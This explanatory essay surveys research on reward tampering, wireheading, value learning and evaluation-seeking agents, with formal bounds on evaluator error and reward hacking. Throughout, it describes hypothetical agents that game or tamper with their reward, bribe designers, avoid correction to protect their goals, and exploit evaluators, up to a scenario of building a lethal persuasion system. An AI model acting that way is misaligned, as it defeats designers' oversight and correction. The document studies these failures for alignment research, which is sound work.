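Hibbard responds to the problem of the box by applying the utility function to the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. The agent infers the state of the world from its observations, and its utility depends on that inferred state. If it reprograms the box to show diamonds, its model contains a box showing false diamonds, so it gains no utility.

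This doesn't work for every function of the state, because the signal an agent receives is itself part of the state of the world, and a function can count that signal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that some utility functions "directly endorse self-delusion". (*Wireheading* is a common name for an agent stimulating its own reward. It comes from experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains.) To rule out such functions, the paper uses ones that depend only on an inner state and not on any delusion the agent has set up. Hibbard replied privately that his own functions differ in spirit from these, although a similar argument seems to protect both.

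The agent also needs an accurate model. Hibbard concedes this in a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, but replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

### Reward tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, put these ideas into one framework. An agent *tampers* with its reward if it inappropriately influences the process that produces the reward, by changing the reward function or corrupting its input. They use causal influence diagrams to determine when an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper.

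Such a diagram has a square node for each of the agent's decisions, a diamond-shaped node for each quantity it wants to maximize, and a round node for everything else. Solid arrows show causal influence, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. The agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of the quantities it maximizes. The diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, since an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

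In the table below, A₁ is the agent's action, S₂ is the resulting state of the world, and R₂ is the reward. Θ₂ is the setting of the reward function, O₂ is the observation the function receives, and Θ₂ᴼ is the relation between the world and that observation.

| Path | What the agent does | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ → S₂ → R₂ | Gets reward by changing the world, as intended | It brings diamonds to the goal |
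| A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ | Changes the reward function | It writes its own software update, which always gives full reward |
| A₁ → Θ₂ᴼ → O₂ → R₂ | Corrupts the function's input | A self-driving car uses a GPS bug to appear to have arrived |

Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal})$$

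The designers want diamonds, so the first parameter, for diamonds, should be +1 and the second, for rocks, should be −1. The agent starts with parameters that wrongly reward rocks. If it passes the square where the user stands, the user corrects them. But the parameters are also squares on the grid, and the agent flips one between −1 and +1 by stepping on it. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent that plans well will set both to +1 and then collect both rocks and diamonds.

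The proposed remedy is *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function. At step k the agent rates all future states with the function it has at step k:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

The only change is from Θₜ to Θₖ, but it turns the agent from a signal-maximizer into a forecaster that can no longer raise its total by changing a later setting.

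Another problem is that the agent may pursue something different after someone changes its function. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to plan for this. One agent expects its later self to follow the changed function, so it tries to keep its present one. In the grid, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The other plans as if its present function would govern all its later actions, even though this may be false. It has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the settings, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds. Everitt and Hutter had earlier expressed the difference as a choice between predicting what happens if the agent adopts a policy now and predicting what happens if it keeps that policy forever.

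Designers who fear accidents to a good reward function may prefer an agent that protects the function, and designers who expect to correct the function will want an agent that ignores the prospect of change. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the choice of learning algorithm may affect which one they get. Some variants of SARSA may naturally produce the protective kind, while Q-learning may produce the other. (Both are standard methods for learning the value of actions from experience.)

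These results assume that certain arrows are missing. For the agent that ignores change, the reward function must not affect the world directly and must rate states of the world, not later settings of itself. If other people can read the function, for instance, the agent may have reason to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. For the protective agent, the function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent may change the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

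The remedy doesn't stop an agent from corrupting the function's input. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time and can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. An ordinary agent covers all four squares with pictures and walks to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues consider two solutions. The first is a reward function that takes the whole history as input and gives reward only if the agent has followed one approved sequence, here a step up, a step to the right and a stop. That works, but designers who know the right sequence could program it directly.

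The second is Hibbard's idea of rating what the agent believes. In this version of the grid, the agent has seen the diamonds before it covers its lens and could uncover the lens later. Training a model to predict future observations therefore encourages it to track where the diamonds really are. But the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90 percent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A function made for the first model would then reward the opposite of what it should. The agent may also learn to form any beliefs that the function misinterprets.

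Even where all of this works, it only removes the incentive to tamper. Everitt and colleagues exclude "gaming", in which an agent gets unintended reward without interfering with the process that produces it. If the function gives high reward to some undesirable state, the agent can still pursue that state. They say that specifying a good reward function remains an open problem. In the diamond example, their remedy rules out plan D but does not prevent plan C if the scoring function counts lookalikes as diamonds. Their results are mathematical and apply to agents that learn while acting in discrete steps. They name experimental tests as important future work.

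### Learning the scoring function

Instead of fixing a scoring function in advance, designers might let the agent learn which one they want. Dewey proposed such a "value learner" in the same 2011 paper. As the forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent has a probability distribution over utility functions and updates it on its history h of actions and observations. It weighs each possible future by how likely its action makes that future, and by how probable each utility function would be if that future came about:

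$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

The weak point is P(U | h), because the agent's own actions help to determine h. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that its designers want diamonds or glass, and that it can make either 100 diamonds or 1,000 pieces of glass. If each piece of the material they want is worth 1, asking the designers and doing as they say has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 550. But the agent could bribe them to say "glass". If it treats the bribed answer as evidence of what they want, it expects a value of 1,000. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes this from direct wireheading because the agent shifts the evidence towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

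The agent has no reason to offer the bribe if it understands that a bribed answer is not evidence of what the designers want. It would still think they were equally likely to want diamonds or glass, so making glass would be worth only 500, less than it expects from asking honestly. Everitt and colleagues generalize this as *uninfluenceable* learning, in which the agent cannot expect to change what it will conclude about the designers' wishes by choosing one action over another.

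They describe two ways to achieve it. In direct learning, the agent tries to maximize the reward function the user really has in mind and treats everything the user does as evidence about it. In the grid, this agent goes to a trustworthy user as soon as it can. In the second method, the agent works out what reward function the user would have given it if it had followed some harmless fixed policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, and then maximizes that function.

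Under assumptions like those above, both agents want to influence the user's feedback only to make it more informative. That is usually welcome, but an agent that wants information might also interrogate the user by force. Direct learning also depends on how the agent thinks the user's feedback relates to the user's wishes. The agent never observes the true reward, so it can't learn this relation from experience, and the designers have to specify it. If they assume that users pursue their wishes more or less rationally, that assumption won't fit feedback that the agent has corrupted.

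### An evaluator that does not exist

Unlike the signal-maximizer, the score-maximizer has no reason to tamper. Its formula contains a fixed function, which gives plan D a score of 0. The 1,000 that the machine emits afterwards doesn't enter into the formula.

Turner illustrates this in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* with a rule that rates each plan as Albert Einstein would after thinking about it for a while. The rule gives every plan a definite rating whether or not Einstein is alive, and the agent cannot raise a plan's rating by bribing, drugging or rewiring him. But it can look for plans that he would overrate, for example because they contain a clever argument with a flaw he would miss. It can find these by reasoning about how Einstein thinks, without acting on the world.

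Tamper-proof hardware therefore doesn't help, and neither does current-RF optimization, since the score-maximizer already uses the current evaluator. The problem is that it aims for a high rating, and plan C is rated higher than plan B. Turner describes the agent as "aligned to the evaluations of the grader" rather than to diamonds. Such an evaluation could be a smart person's best guess about how many diamonds a plan leads to.

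The score-maximizer and the signal-maximizer are both evaluation-seeking, but they differ over what counts as the evaluator's output, and therefore over whether the evaluator is something in the world they can change.

### An evaluator in two parts

It is less clear where an agent belongs if its evaluator has two parts, a predictor that estimates what a plan will lead to and a scoring rule that rates the result:

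$$G(p) = \sum_w P_G(w \mid p)\,S(w)$$

In the 2022 forum debate, the participant who had asked for agents that make the right decisions for the right reasons argued that such an agent may or may not be evaluation-seeking. If it wants S to be high for what really happens, it treats the scoring rule as correct by definition and the predictor as fallible. It will then avoid plans that fool the predictor, because their results would disappoint it too. If it wants G itself to be high, an overoptimistic forecast is as good to it as an accurate one, so it has a reason to look for weaknesses in the predictor.

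Suppose that, in the example of the four plans, S counts real diamonds correctly and all of the evaluator's mistakes come from its predictor, which estimates 70 diamonds for plan B and 95 for plan C. A score-maximizer wants a high G, so it picks C. A forecaster has the same evaluator but wants a high S for the real outcome and makes its own forecast, so it picks B.

A critic objected that the distinction is less sharp than it looks. If nothing in the agent can reflect on whether its evaluator is right, then the evaluator cannot be "mistaken" from the agent's point of view. AIXI, for example, pursues a reward that comes from outside, and it would not do better by its own standards if it stopped. The first participant accepted this point. The critic added that an evaluation-seeking agent that can reflect will guard against errors just as an agent that values diamonds will. An agent that wants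 to believe it has made diamonds may plan to put electrodes in its brain, but it may first study neuroscience to make sure it will still be the one who has the belief. The critic saw no basic difference between this and a diamond-maker considering how many impurities a diamond can contain.

The comparison shows that both agents can be careful. But the agent with the electrodes is checking whether its plan will give it the belief it wants, and it doesn't care whether the belief is true. Similarly, an agent that wants a high G may check that it has calculated G correctly, but it has no reason to correct a forecast that makes G too high. The first participant therefore seems right that the two agents have different goals. It doesn't follow that one is safer, and the critic's main point was that designers can fail with either.

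The distinction is hardest to apply when the agent uses one predictor both to model the world and as part of its evaluator. P and P_G are then the same, so an agent that wants diamonds and an agent that wants a high G rank all plans identically. They differ in when they will test a forecast they doubt. The first will give up a few diamonds to run a test that may keep it from choosing a worthless plan, while the second will run the test only if the result can raise G.

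The debate also considered an agent that keeps revising its plan whenever its own diamond values favour the consequences it predicts. The critic asked why this was not evaluation-seeking, since the agent was looking for plans that some part of it rated highly. The two sides seem to have agreed that it was not, and that an agent is evaluation-seeking if it chooses whatever an idealized version of a person would most approve of. Another participant had said that the criterion is whether the evaluator's output is the main or only thing the agent optimizes, not whether the agent uses an evaluator at all.

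## Why valuing the evaluator's output for its own sake breaks alignment

Turner made his case against evaluation-seeking agents in two essays in 2022, the second of which is *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*. He supposes that the diamond designers' training has gone exactly as they hoped and that their agent wants high scores and nothing else. By the usual definition this agent is inner-aligned, yet Turner argues that it will stop making diamonds once it is capable enough. His argument comes to four premises and a conclusion:

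1. The agent's terminal goal is a high score from the evaluator.
2. The evaluator makes large upward errors on some plans, meaning that it scores them far above their real worth.
3. The agent is able to find such plans.
4. At least one of them scores higher than any honest plan the agent can find.
5. Therefore a capable agent chooses a plan that fools the evaluator, and the designers don't get their diamonds.

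An agent that maximizes its score can fail without tampering with anything, because it will choose convincing fake diamonds if they score higher. The argument still allows designers to use an evaluator's scores in training, provided that the resulting agent wants diamonds. Turner objects to designs that make the score itself the goal. These include approval-directed agents, which take whichever action an overseer would rate most highly, and agents that aim at the verdict of an idealized judge, such as a simulation of what humanity would decide after long reflection.

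Even an elaborate evaluator can make large upward errors. Turner gives several examples:

| How the evaluator scores a plan | What could earn an enormous score |
|---|---|
| People with enhanced abilities think about the plan for 5,000 years and write down how many diamonds they expect over the next century | A long series of actions that impairs their thinking as they study it, so that they stop early and write down a huge number |
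| A model predicts the state of the world in 100 years, and a formula counts the diamond crystals in it | Diamonds that exist only around the time of the count, a plan whose effects the model gets wrong, or some other material that fits the formula |
| The agent's own concept of a diamond responds to the predicted future, and a stronger response means a higher score | Objects that set off the concept more strongly than diamonds do |

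Turner has a parallel complaint about exhaustive search. An agent that compares every possible plan will come across some that its own concept of a diamond misjudges, even if it doesn't want to be wrong about diamonds.

Turner doubts that a simpler goal would help. If the complexity of human values were the problem, it should be easier to build a safe evaluator for petting dogs, planting flowers or playing tic-tac-toe. He thinks a superintelligent agent would exploit those evaluators too. Even for tic-tac-toe, where a child can check who has won, the evaluator has to score whole plans for acting in the world. Some of those plans contain no game, only something that confuses whoever reads them.

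Turner also argues that wanting high diamond scores is not close to wanting diamonds. Suppose one fanatical collector prefers pink diamonds and another prefers white ones. Each would disappoint the other a little, but if both became superintelligent, both would make diamonds. Turner expects that an agent that wants high evaluations would not, because its goal concerns a judgment about diamonds. If it can get that judgment without making diamonds, it has no further reason to make them.

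### Two children

Turner illustrates the argument with a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. Suppose she could make him care intensely about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard and behaving well, or make him care about actually working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first child "evaluation-child" and the second "value-child".

Evaluation-child has a mental model of his mother. He uses it to imagine the consequences of each plan he thinks of, rate the plan once for hard work and once for good behaviour, and add the two ratings. He chooses the plan with the highest total. Value-child predicts what he would be doing under a plan and discards the plan if he would not be working hard.

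As long as the mother is smarter than her son, the two children act much the same. Both study and behave, and she begins to relax.

Then evaluation-child gets a little smarter. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher that biases her judgment without her noticing, and his model of her reproduces the bias. Plans that keep him near the gym teacher score slightly higher, so he spends more time around the gym and puts a little less effort into schoolwork. Value-child keeps working because he would gain nothing from being near the gym teacher.

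Later, evaluation-child understands his mother well enough to write out how she judges plans as a procedure and look for weak points. He may find that if he scribbles certain symbols on an unused blackboard with his head tilted 63 degrees to the left, his model of her returns 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9, which is more than any amount of homework could score. Value-child is just as clever by then, but he uses his intelligence partly to keep his values stable, because he predicts that a lazier future self would do less work. He still makes small mistakes, such as eating too much candy and coming to like it more than he intended.

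Finally, both become superintelligent. Evaluation-child can now write an argument so persuasive that his model of his mother returns the largest number it can represent. He may find it easier to build a second AI system to do the persuading. In Turner's worst case, the second system kills everyone, and the plan to build it still scores far higher than anything his mother meant to encourage.

Value-child may also do harm, since his values may be wrong and a superintelligent agent's values matter a great deal. He can also be fooled. One reader imagined him picking up some popular neuroscience, concluding that surgery would make him concentrate better, asking a friend to operate, and dying as a result. Turner agreed that this could happen and that it would be an upward error. But value-child would have dropped the plan if he had understood it, because he did not want a plan that merely looked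 good to him. Evaluation-child would understand that the blackboard trick involves no work and carry it out anyway.

The story makes some generous assumptions. The child's model of the mother's judgment never becomes less naive, and it never flags a score a million times higher than normal. Value-child also receives exactly the values his mother intended, though when a commenter asked how to do that, Turner replied that he didn't know how to do it perfectly. The thought experiment shows how two goals that agree at first can diverge as an agent becomes more capable, but not that every evaluator can be exploited with something like the blackboard trick.

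### The optimizer's curse

An agent can choose an overrated plan without looking for one. If it scores many plans with some random error and picks the highest-scoring one, that plan's score will usually be due partly to luck. This is the *optimizer's curse*. Turner's argument depends on a very strong version of it, but the ordinary version is easy to calculate.

Let V be a plan's real worth and ε the evaluator's error, so that the score is S = V + ε. Assume that V and ε are independent and that both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since worth and error then have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given score:

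$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \frac{s}{2}$$

Now suppose the agent scores n plans and picks the best-scored one. If $m_n$ is the average value of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{best}}] = \sqrt{2}\,m_n, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{best}}] = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt{2}}$$

For 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 plans, $m_n$ is about 1.54, 3.24 and 4.86. This gives:

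| Plans scored | Average score of the chosen plan | Average worth of the chosen plan | Average worth of the truly best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The chosen plan is worth half its score. That is still much better than an average plan, which is worth 0, and the chosen plan's worth rises as the agent scores more plans. However many plans the agent scores, the designers get about 29 percent less than they would with a perfect evaluator. Even if the standard deviation of the errors were 3 instead of 1, the best-scored of a million plans would be worth about 1.5. Ordinary errors like these make the result disappointing, but they give no reason to expect a catastrophe.

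The outcome is different if the evaluator has a rare but serious flaw. Suppose that one plan in 100,000 is worthless but contains something that makes the evaluator return a score of 20, far above what any other plan is likely to score. An agent that scores ten plans has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one of these, and an agent that scores a thousand has about a 1 percent chance. An agent that scores a million will almost certainly find at least one and choose it, so the average worth of its choice falls from 3.4 to almost zero. If these plans are harmful rather than worthless, the result is worse.

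Turner's argument therefore works only if the evaluator makes large errors that the agent can find. Random errors can also be large enough if their distribution has heavy tails, so that extreme values are fairly common. The calculation assumes that the agent draws its plans at random, so it understates the danger from an agent that wants high scores and understands its evaluator. Such an agent can work out what makes the evaluator return 20 and build a plan with that feature, even if only one plan in a trillion has it.

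An outcome-valuing agent that knows about the curse will try to correct for it. In the example without the flaw, it would halve every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. When some plans are harder to judge than others, though, it should discount the harder ones more, and may then choose differently. The usual remedy is Bayesian. The agent starts with an estimate of how good plans tend to be and distrusts scores far above it. As Turner's first essay notes, this works only as well as the starting estimates, and a very wide search is likely to find the plans for which they are badly wrong. An evaluation-seeking agent has no use for the remedy, because it wanted a score of 20 and got one.

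### Lists of approved plans

Some evaluators do not make the large upward errors that the argument assumes. One reader gave Turner the example of a scoring rule that awards 1 to the plan of sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in one exact way, and 0 to every other plan. An agent that maximizes this score will sit down and chew gum, because the rule has no errors to exploit.

In *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*, Turner conceded that the optimizer's curse can't hurt designers who only approve a few plans they have written themselves. He narrowed his claim to say that nobody knows how to build an agent that searches over all plans for acting in the real world and chooses one that does what its designers want but that they could not have specified themselves. He thinks this holds even for modest tasks, such as picking five flowers or making ten diamonds.

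The narrower claim still covers most of the reasons for building a capable agent, since people who can write out the plan hardly need one. But there are many possibilities between a fixed list and a judge who will score anything. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussions, proposed spending the first 4,999 of the 5,000 years that Turner's example allows for evaluating a plan on careful self-improvement, then returning an error message instead of reading the plan if it still seemed unsafe to judge. Turner answered that the agent would find a way to fool any procedure that wasn't perfectly robust. That seems too quick, because an evaluator that refuses to score most plans gives the agent fewer chances to fool it, although it also rules out many good plans.

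Dai also suggested an idealized judge that first works out which program wise designers would recommend. It then compares each plan letter by letter with "run this program and shut down", giving 1 to an exact match and 0 to everything else. Turner called this a good point, but tentatively replied that a judge would usually have to understand a plan in its context, and might then mistake a dangerous program in another programming language for the recommended one.

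Designers can also cap the score. If no plan can score above 1, a plan that fools the evaluator can at best tie with a good one. Turner accepts that some good plans might get full marks, but he expects that many bad ones would too. An agent that only wants the score would then have no reason to prefer the good ones.

What the agent does in a tie then depends on how it chooses. Suppose it picks at random among all plans whose score exceeds some threshold, a method called satisficing. Turner argues that this favours whichever route to a high score takes the fewest steps. If the agent has b possible actions at each of T steps, and a trick that guarantees the top score uses up k steps, then the agent can fill the remaining steps in

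$$b^{\,T-k}$$

ways without losing the score. With ten possible actions, a trick that is five steps shorter than another will appear in 100,000 times as many top-scoring plans. This is why Turner worries about the plan in which evaluation-child builds a second system to do his persuading. If building the system takes fewer steps than persuading his mother directly, a random choice will almost always land on it. However, the calculation assumes that every sequence of actions is equally likely, and few real planners work that way. An agent could instead choose at random from the better part of some set of ordinary plans, which researchers call quantilizing. Turner's objection is that someone must then say which set, and how large a part of it still consists mostly of plans that make diamonds.

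### Agents that consider only a few plans

Real agents do not compare every possible plan. Turner says he usually considers three at most, and that upward errors among so few tend to be small. If he is choosing between three research directions and is grumpy when he thinks about the second, he may pass over the best one, but he doesn't expect the mistake to kill him. He concludes that exhaustive search is a poor model of how intelligent agents think.

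Rohin Shah replied to Turner that considering only two or three plans does not by itself make an agent safer. Those plans are presumably not random, so we have to ask how the agent came up with them. The calculation above supports his point. If an agent tends to think of the three plans that would score highest out of a million, choosing the best of the three gives the same result as scoring all million.

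Shah considered several ways a short list of plans might be safe. The agent might keep to plans similar to those that people or machines have already tried, so we know roughly how they turn out. He thought this would help for a while, but people would eventually want very novel plans. The agent might draw only on some safe subset of plans, but then its designers would have to say what the subset is and why the agent stays inside it. If the agent's values determine which plans it thinks of, safety depends on whether training produced the right values. And if nothing selects the plans very strongly, the agent probably isn't very capable.

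Turner answered that agents with different goals use their planning ability differently. An agent that wants diamonds and can reflect on its own thinking will avoid lines of thought that are likely to mislead it. He compared this to a person who decides not to dwell on an entity that is trying to manipulate them. An evaluation-seeking agent will use the same ability to look for misleading plans. This is a reason to care about the agent's goal, but it also means that a short list of plans offers no protection when the goal is a high score, because evaluation-child needs to think of only one plan if that plan is the blackboard trick.

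Dai doubted that even well-meaning agents avoid the problem. People consider few plans and still invent or join cults and destructive ideologies, some of which begin with someone sincerely trying to answer a hard question. An AI system as competent as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and would then come across dangerous ideas at least as often. Turner attributed most human cases to other people who shape ideas to win converts. But he told Dai that the example of religions made him think dangerous thoughts are more common than he had assumed.

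### A system that works against itself

Turner also objects to evaluation-seeking designs even if the evaluator is robust. He quotes the *non-adversarial principle* that "we should not be constructing a computation that is trying to hurt us". Even if the computation never finds a way to hurt us, we have wasted the computing power. The passage he quotes compares this to building a toaster with a heating element and then adding a tiny refrigerator to cool the toast.

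In the diamond system, one part searches for plans that get high scores, including any that exploit the evaluator, while the evaluator tries not to be exploited. The designers hope that the evaluator will win and that diamonds will result. Turner contrasts this with combining several agents that all want diamonds. The designers would then only have to make the agents cooperate, rather than get diamonds out of a contest in which one side doesn't care about them.

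The same reasoning led to a dispute about competition. Dai argued that designers cannot give up searching for the highest-scoring plan, because a rival system that does search for it would win in a fair contest. Turner thought the searching system would be at a disadvantage, because it has to defend its own judgment against the misleading plans its search turns up, while an agent that chooses what to think about can spend that effort on its goal. Neither offered evidence about the size of these effects, which presumably depends on how common misleading plans are.

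Charles Foster, who had commented on drafts of both essays, took the principle further. He argued that evaluation-seeking is a way of thinking that works against itself, so any agent, even one with bad goals, should on reflection give it up for the agent's own benefit.

Shah's counterexample was AIXI, which has no standard apart from its reward and so has no internal conflict. An agent can therefore be both evaluation-seeking and consistent.

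Foster conceded that he had "claimed too much", since his charge applies only to agents that can regard their evaluator as mistaken.

The agent is still in conflict with the people who built it. Turner said this conflict was what he had meant all along. Foster said that when the designers' system works as they intended, one program is inspecting another for ways to make it crash or misbehave, and that the designers should expect this rather than regard it as an accident. Shah replied that an agent with a slightly wrong goal of its own is also in conflict with its designers, which raises the question of whether giving the agent the goal directly would be any better.

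Without the claim about internal conflict, the non-adversarial principle gives designers a reason to avoid a contest that they may lose and that would use up resources even if they won, but it doesn't show that they will lose.

### Whether the evaluator can hold up

Whether the designers get the outcome they intended depends on how robust the evaluator is relative to the agent's ability to exploit it. Shah pointed out that an evaluator can make mistakes and still be "sufficiently robust that the agent can't exploit any errors it would make". A flaw does no harm if the agent can't find it or would gain less from exploiting it than from honest work. The premises are therefore claims about a particular agent and evaluator, and an evaluator that is safe for today's agent may not be safe for a more capable one.

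Turner doubts that improving the agent and the evaluator together would keep the evaluator ahead at every stage. Judging a plan is usually easier than coming up with one, but he argues that this is no longer true when the agent knows how the evaluator works and designs its plans to defeat it. He suspects that even a human judge would not be safe against a human-level agent whose only aim was a high rating, and he sees no reason why the judge's position should improve as both become more intelligent.

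One commenter questioned whether the openness of the real world matters much here, since an agent whose evaluator is just a function in its head can search any domain for inputs that confuse that function. Turner answered that more can happen in an open domain, and that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. He thinks it would be far harder to devise a position in the video game *Dota 2* that its judge would rate absurdly highly than to devise such a situation in the real world, which can play on the judge's particular fears and desires. For the same reason, he expects an approval-directed agent with only a few simple actions to cause little trouble of this kind, but if each action can be three paragraphs of English text, he expects a smart agent to find some that exploit its overseer.

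Designers may hope that the evaluator will reward plans for improving the evaluator, so that the agent helps to remove its flaws. Foster added that at least one of these plans has to score higher than every plan that tricks the evaluator, or the agent will use a trick instead.

Turner also thinks that excluding every plan designed to fool the evaluator would still leave a problem. Suppose a person rates how much happiness a plan will bring, seeing each plan alone and remembering no other ratings. A plan to help at a soup kitchen and work with children could reasonably get a 20 or a 0.1, depending on the scale the person settles on. An agent that can predict this will choose a plan for which the person settles on a generous scale, even if the plan contains no deception. The problem seems less serious for the diamond agent, since a count of diamonds has a natural unit, but the judge could still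 be inconsistent about how to count uncertain or distant ones.

In 2022, Turner was about 95 percent confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90 percent confident that this will remain true even if the evaluator is reasonably smarter than the agent. He did not derive these figures from a model or an experiment, and he did not define "secure", so they are best read as a statement of how strongly he held the view. The figures are about evaluators, not the agents that training produces. Turner told Shah that he did not expect common training methods to yield evaluation-seeking agents, and that he was thankful for it.

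Another commenter accepted a more limited version of the prediction. They thought an evaluation-seeking agent is likely to fail catastrophically if people or some other simple process specify the evaluator from outside, rather than letting it become more sophisticated through learning as the range of possible plans grows. Failure is also more likely if the evaluator judges a plan only by its eventual consequences and ignores other warning signs, such as a resemblance to known forms of manipulation, or if the search covers huge numbers of wildly unusual plans instead of a small number of familiar ones.

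## How accurate an evaluator must be

An evaluator's errors hurt the designers only if the agent can find them and gains by exploiting them. Let V(p) be the intended worth of a plan p, G(p) its score, and F the set of plans the agent can find. The agent carries out g, the plan in F with the highest score. Maximizing the score serves the designers perfectly if g is also the plan in F with the highest worth. G can be wrong about every plan and still meet this condition. It might score every plan at twice its worth, or rank the mediocre plans in the wrong order but give the best plan the highest score.

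Designers can seldom count on that, so it helps to know how much they can lose when the top-scored plan is not the best.

### Two bounds

Suppose G and V never differ by more than e for any plan in F, and let b be the best plan in F. The worth of g is at least its score minus e. Its score is at least as high as b's, and b's score is at least b's worth minus e:

$$V(g) \;\ge\; G(g) - e \;\ge\; G(b) - e \;\ge\; V(b) - 2e$$

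If the evaluator's score for a plan is never off by more than e, the plan the agent chooses is within 2e of the best. For example, if the evaluator is never off by more than 5 diamonds, the designers lose at most 10. They can lose all 10 if the best plan is worth 100 and another is worth 90 but both score 95, because the agent then has no reason to prefer the better one.

This bound requires an evaluator that is accurate about every plan, including absurd ones. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found that in many realistic cases the score and the truth differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations, so no useful e exists.

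A one-sided version asks for less. Suppose the evaluator overrates no plan in F by more than e, and there is one good plan q in F that it underrates by at most d. Then

$$V(g) \;\ge\; G(g) - e \;\ge\; G(q) - e \;\ge\; V(q) - d - e$$

Suppose q is worth 100, e is 5 and d is 10. Then q scores at least 100 − 10 = 90. The winner also scores at least 90, and its score exceeds its worth by at most 5, so the designers get at least 90 − 5 = 85.

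The evaluator may underrate every plan other than q by any amount, because a low score can only keep that plan from being chosen. If a plan worth 300 scores 0, the designers miss something better than q, but they still get at least 85. Overrating a plan is also harmless if its score stays below q's. A worthless plan that scores 60 cannot beat one that scores 90, so the limit e has to hold only for plans that score at least as high as q. Designers can therefore use an evaluator that gives low scores to everything they don't understand, provided that it gives one good plan a high score.

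If the agent's search is imperfect and it settles for a plan whose score is within s of the highest, the bound still holds, but the guarantee drops by s. If the agent wants the evaluator to emit a large number and can alter the evaluator, G has to be the number emitted after any alteration, so that a plan to tamper is treated like any other overrated plan.

The value of e depends on the agent as well as the evaluator, because F is the set of plans the agent can find. In the earlier example of four plans, the evaluator gives plan A a score of 80, which is its true worth, and underrates plan B. An agent that knows only these two plans chooses A and makes 80 diamonds. Once it thinks of plan C, which scores 95 for worthless fakes, e rises from 0 to 95 and the guarantee becomes useless, even though the evaluator hasn't changed. Greater ability can also help. If the agent then finds an honest plan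 worth 200 that scores 150, plan C no longer has the highest score. As the agent finds more plans, the outcome depends on whether the best honest plan still scores higher than the best trick.

Designers also have trouble measuring e. They can test the evaluator on plans they come up with, but its worst error may be on a plan that only the agent can find.

### Proxies that never reverse a preference

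One might hope to avoid the question of reach by choosing a score that never favours the worse of two options. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study when this is possible. They compare policies by their expected total reward J and call two reward functions *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ that the two functions rank in opposite orders:

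$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is really worth 1, but the score counts only the attic and the bedroom. A worse set of clean rooms then never scores higher than a better one. If the score counts only the attic, however, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much.

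The safe score is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9 but is worth 1.9, so the score ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for environments with finitely many states and actions. If the agent may choose from all policies, a score can avoid every such reversal only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the score or the true reward is constant.

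The proof is simplest for an agent that may toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow one of two policies throughout. If the score and the true reward are both non-constant and never rank two policies in opposite orders, they share a best policy and a worst policy. Mixtures of these two policies reach every value in between. For any policy π, one mixture ties with π by the score and one ties with it by the true reward. If these mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would rank above π by one function and below it by the other. So they are the same mixture for every π, and the two functions rank all policies identically. A harder proof covers agents without the coin. It also covers policies that are nearly optimal by the score, so it doesn't help to assume that the agent scores well.

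Non-trivial safe scores do exist if the agent has only a finite list of policies, as in the cleaning example without randomness. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this result, which fails if the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) all lie on one line.

The same work extends the definition to prediction errors, which matter when an evaluator forecasts a plan's results and then rates them. A forecasting model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. Exploitability is again essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and here a finite set does not guarantee that a non-trivial unexploitable model exists. If designers tolerate such reversals up to some size ε, they can avoid exploitation within a limited planning horizon.

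Designers can usually tolerate some reversals, though. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 3 respectively, and the score gives one point for each room. The score then ranks the attic and bedroom together (2 points, worth 2.5) above the kitchen (1 point, worth 3), so the pair is hackable. But a robot with time for all three rooms will clean them all, which is the best possible outcome. The reversal causes a loss only if the robot has to choose, for instance because its battery lasts for either the kitchen or the other two rooms, and then the loss is 0.5.

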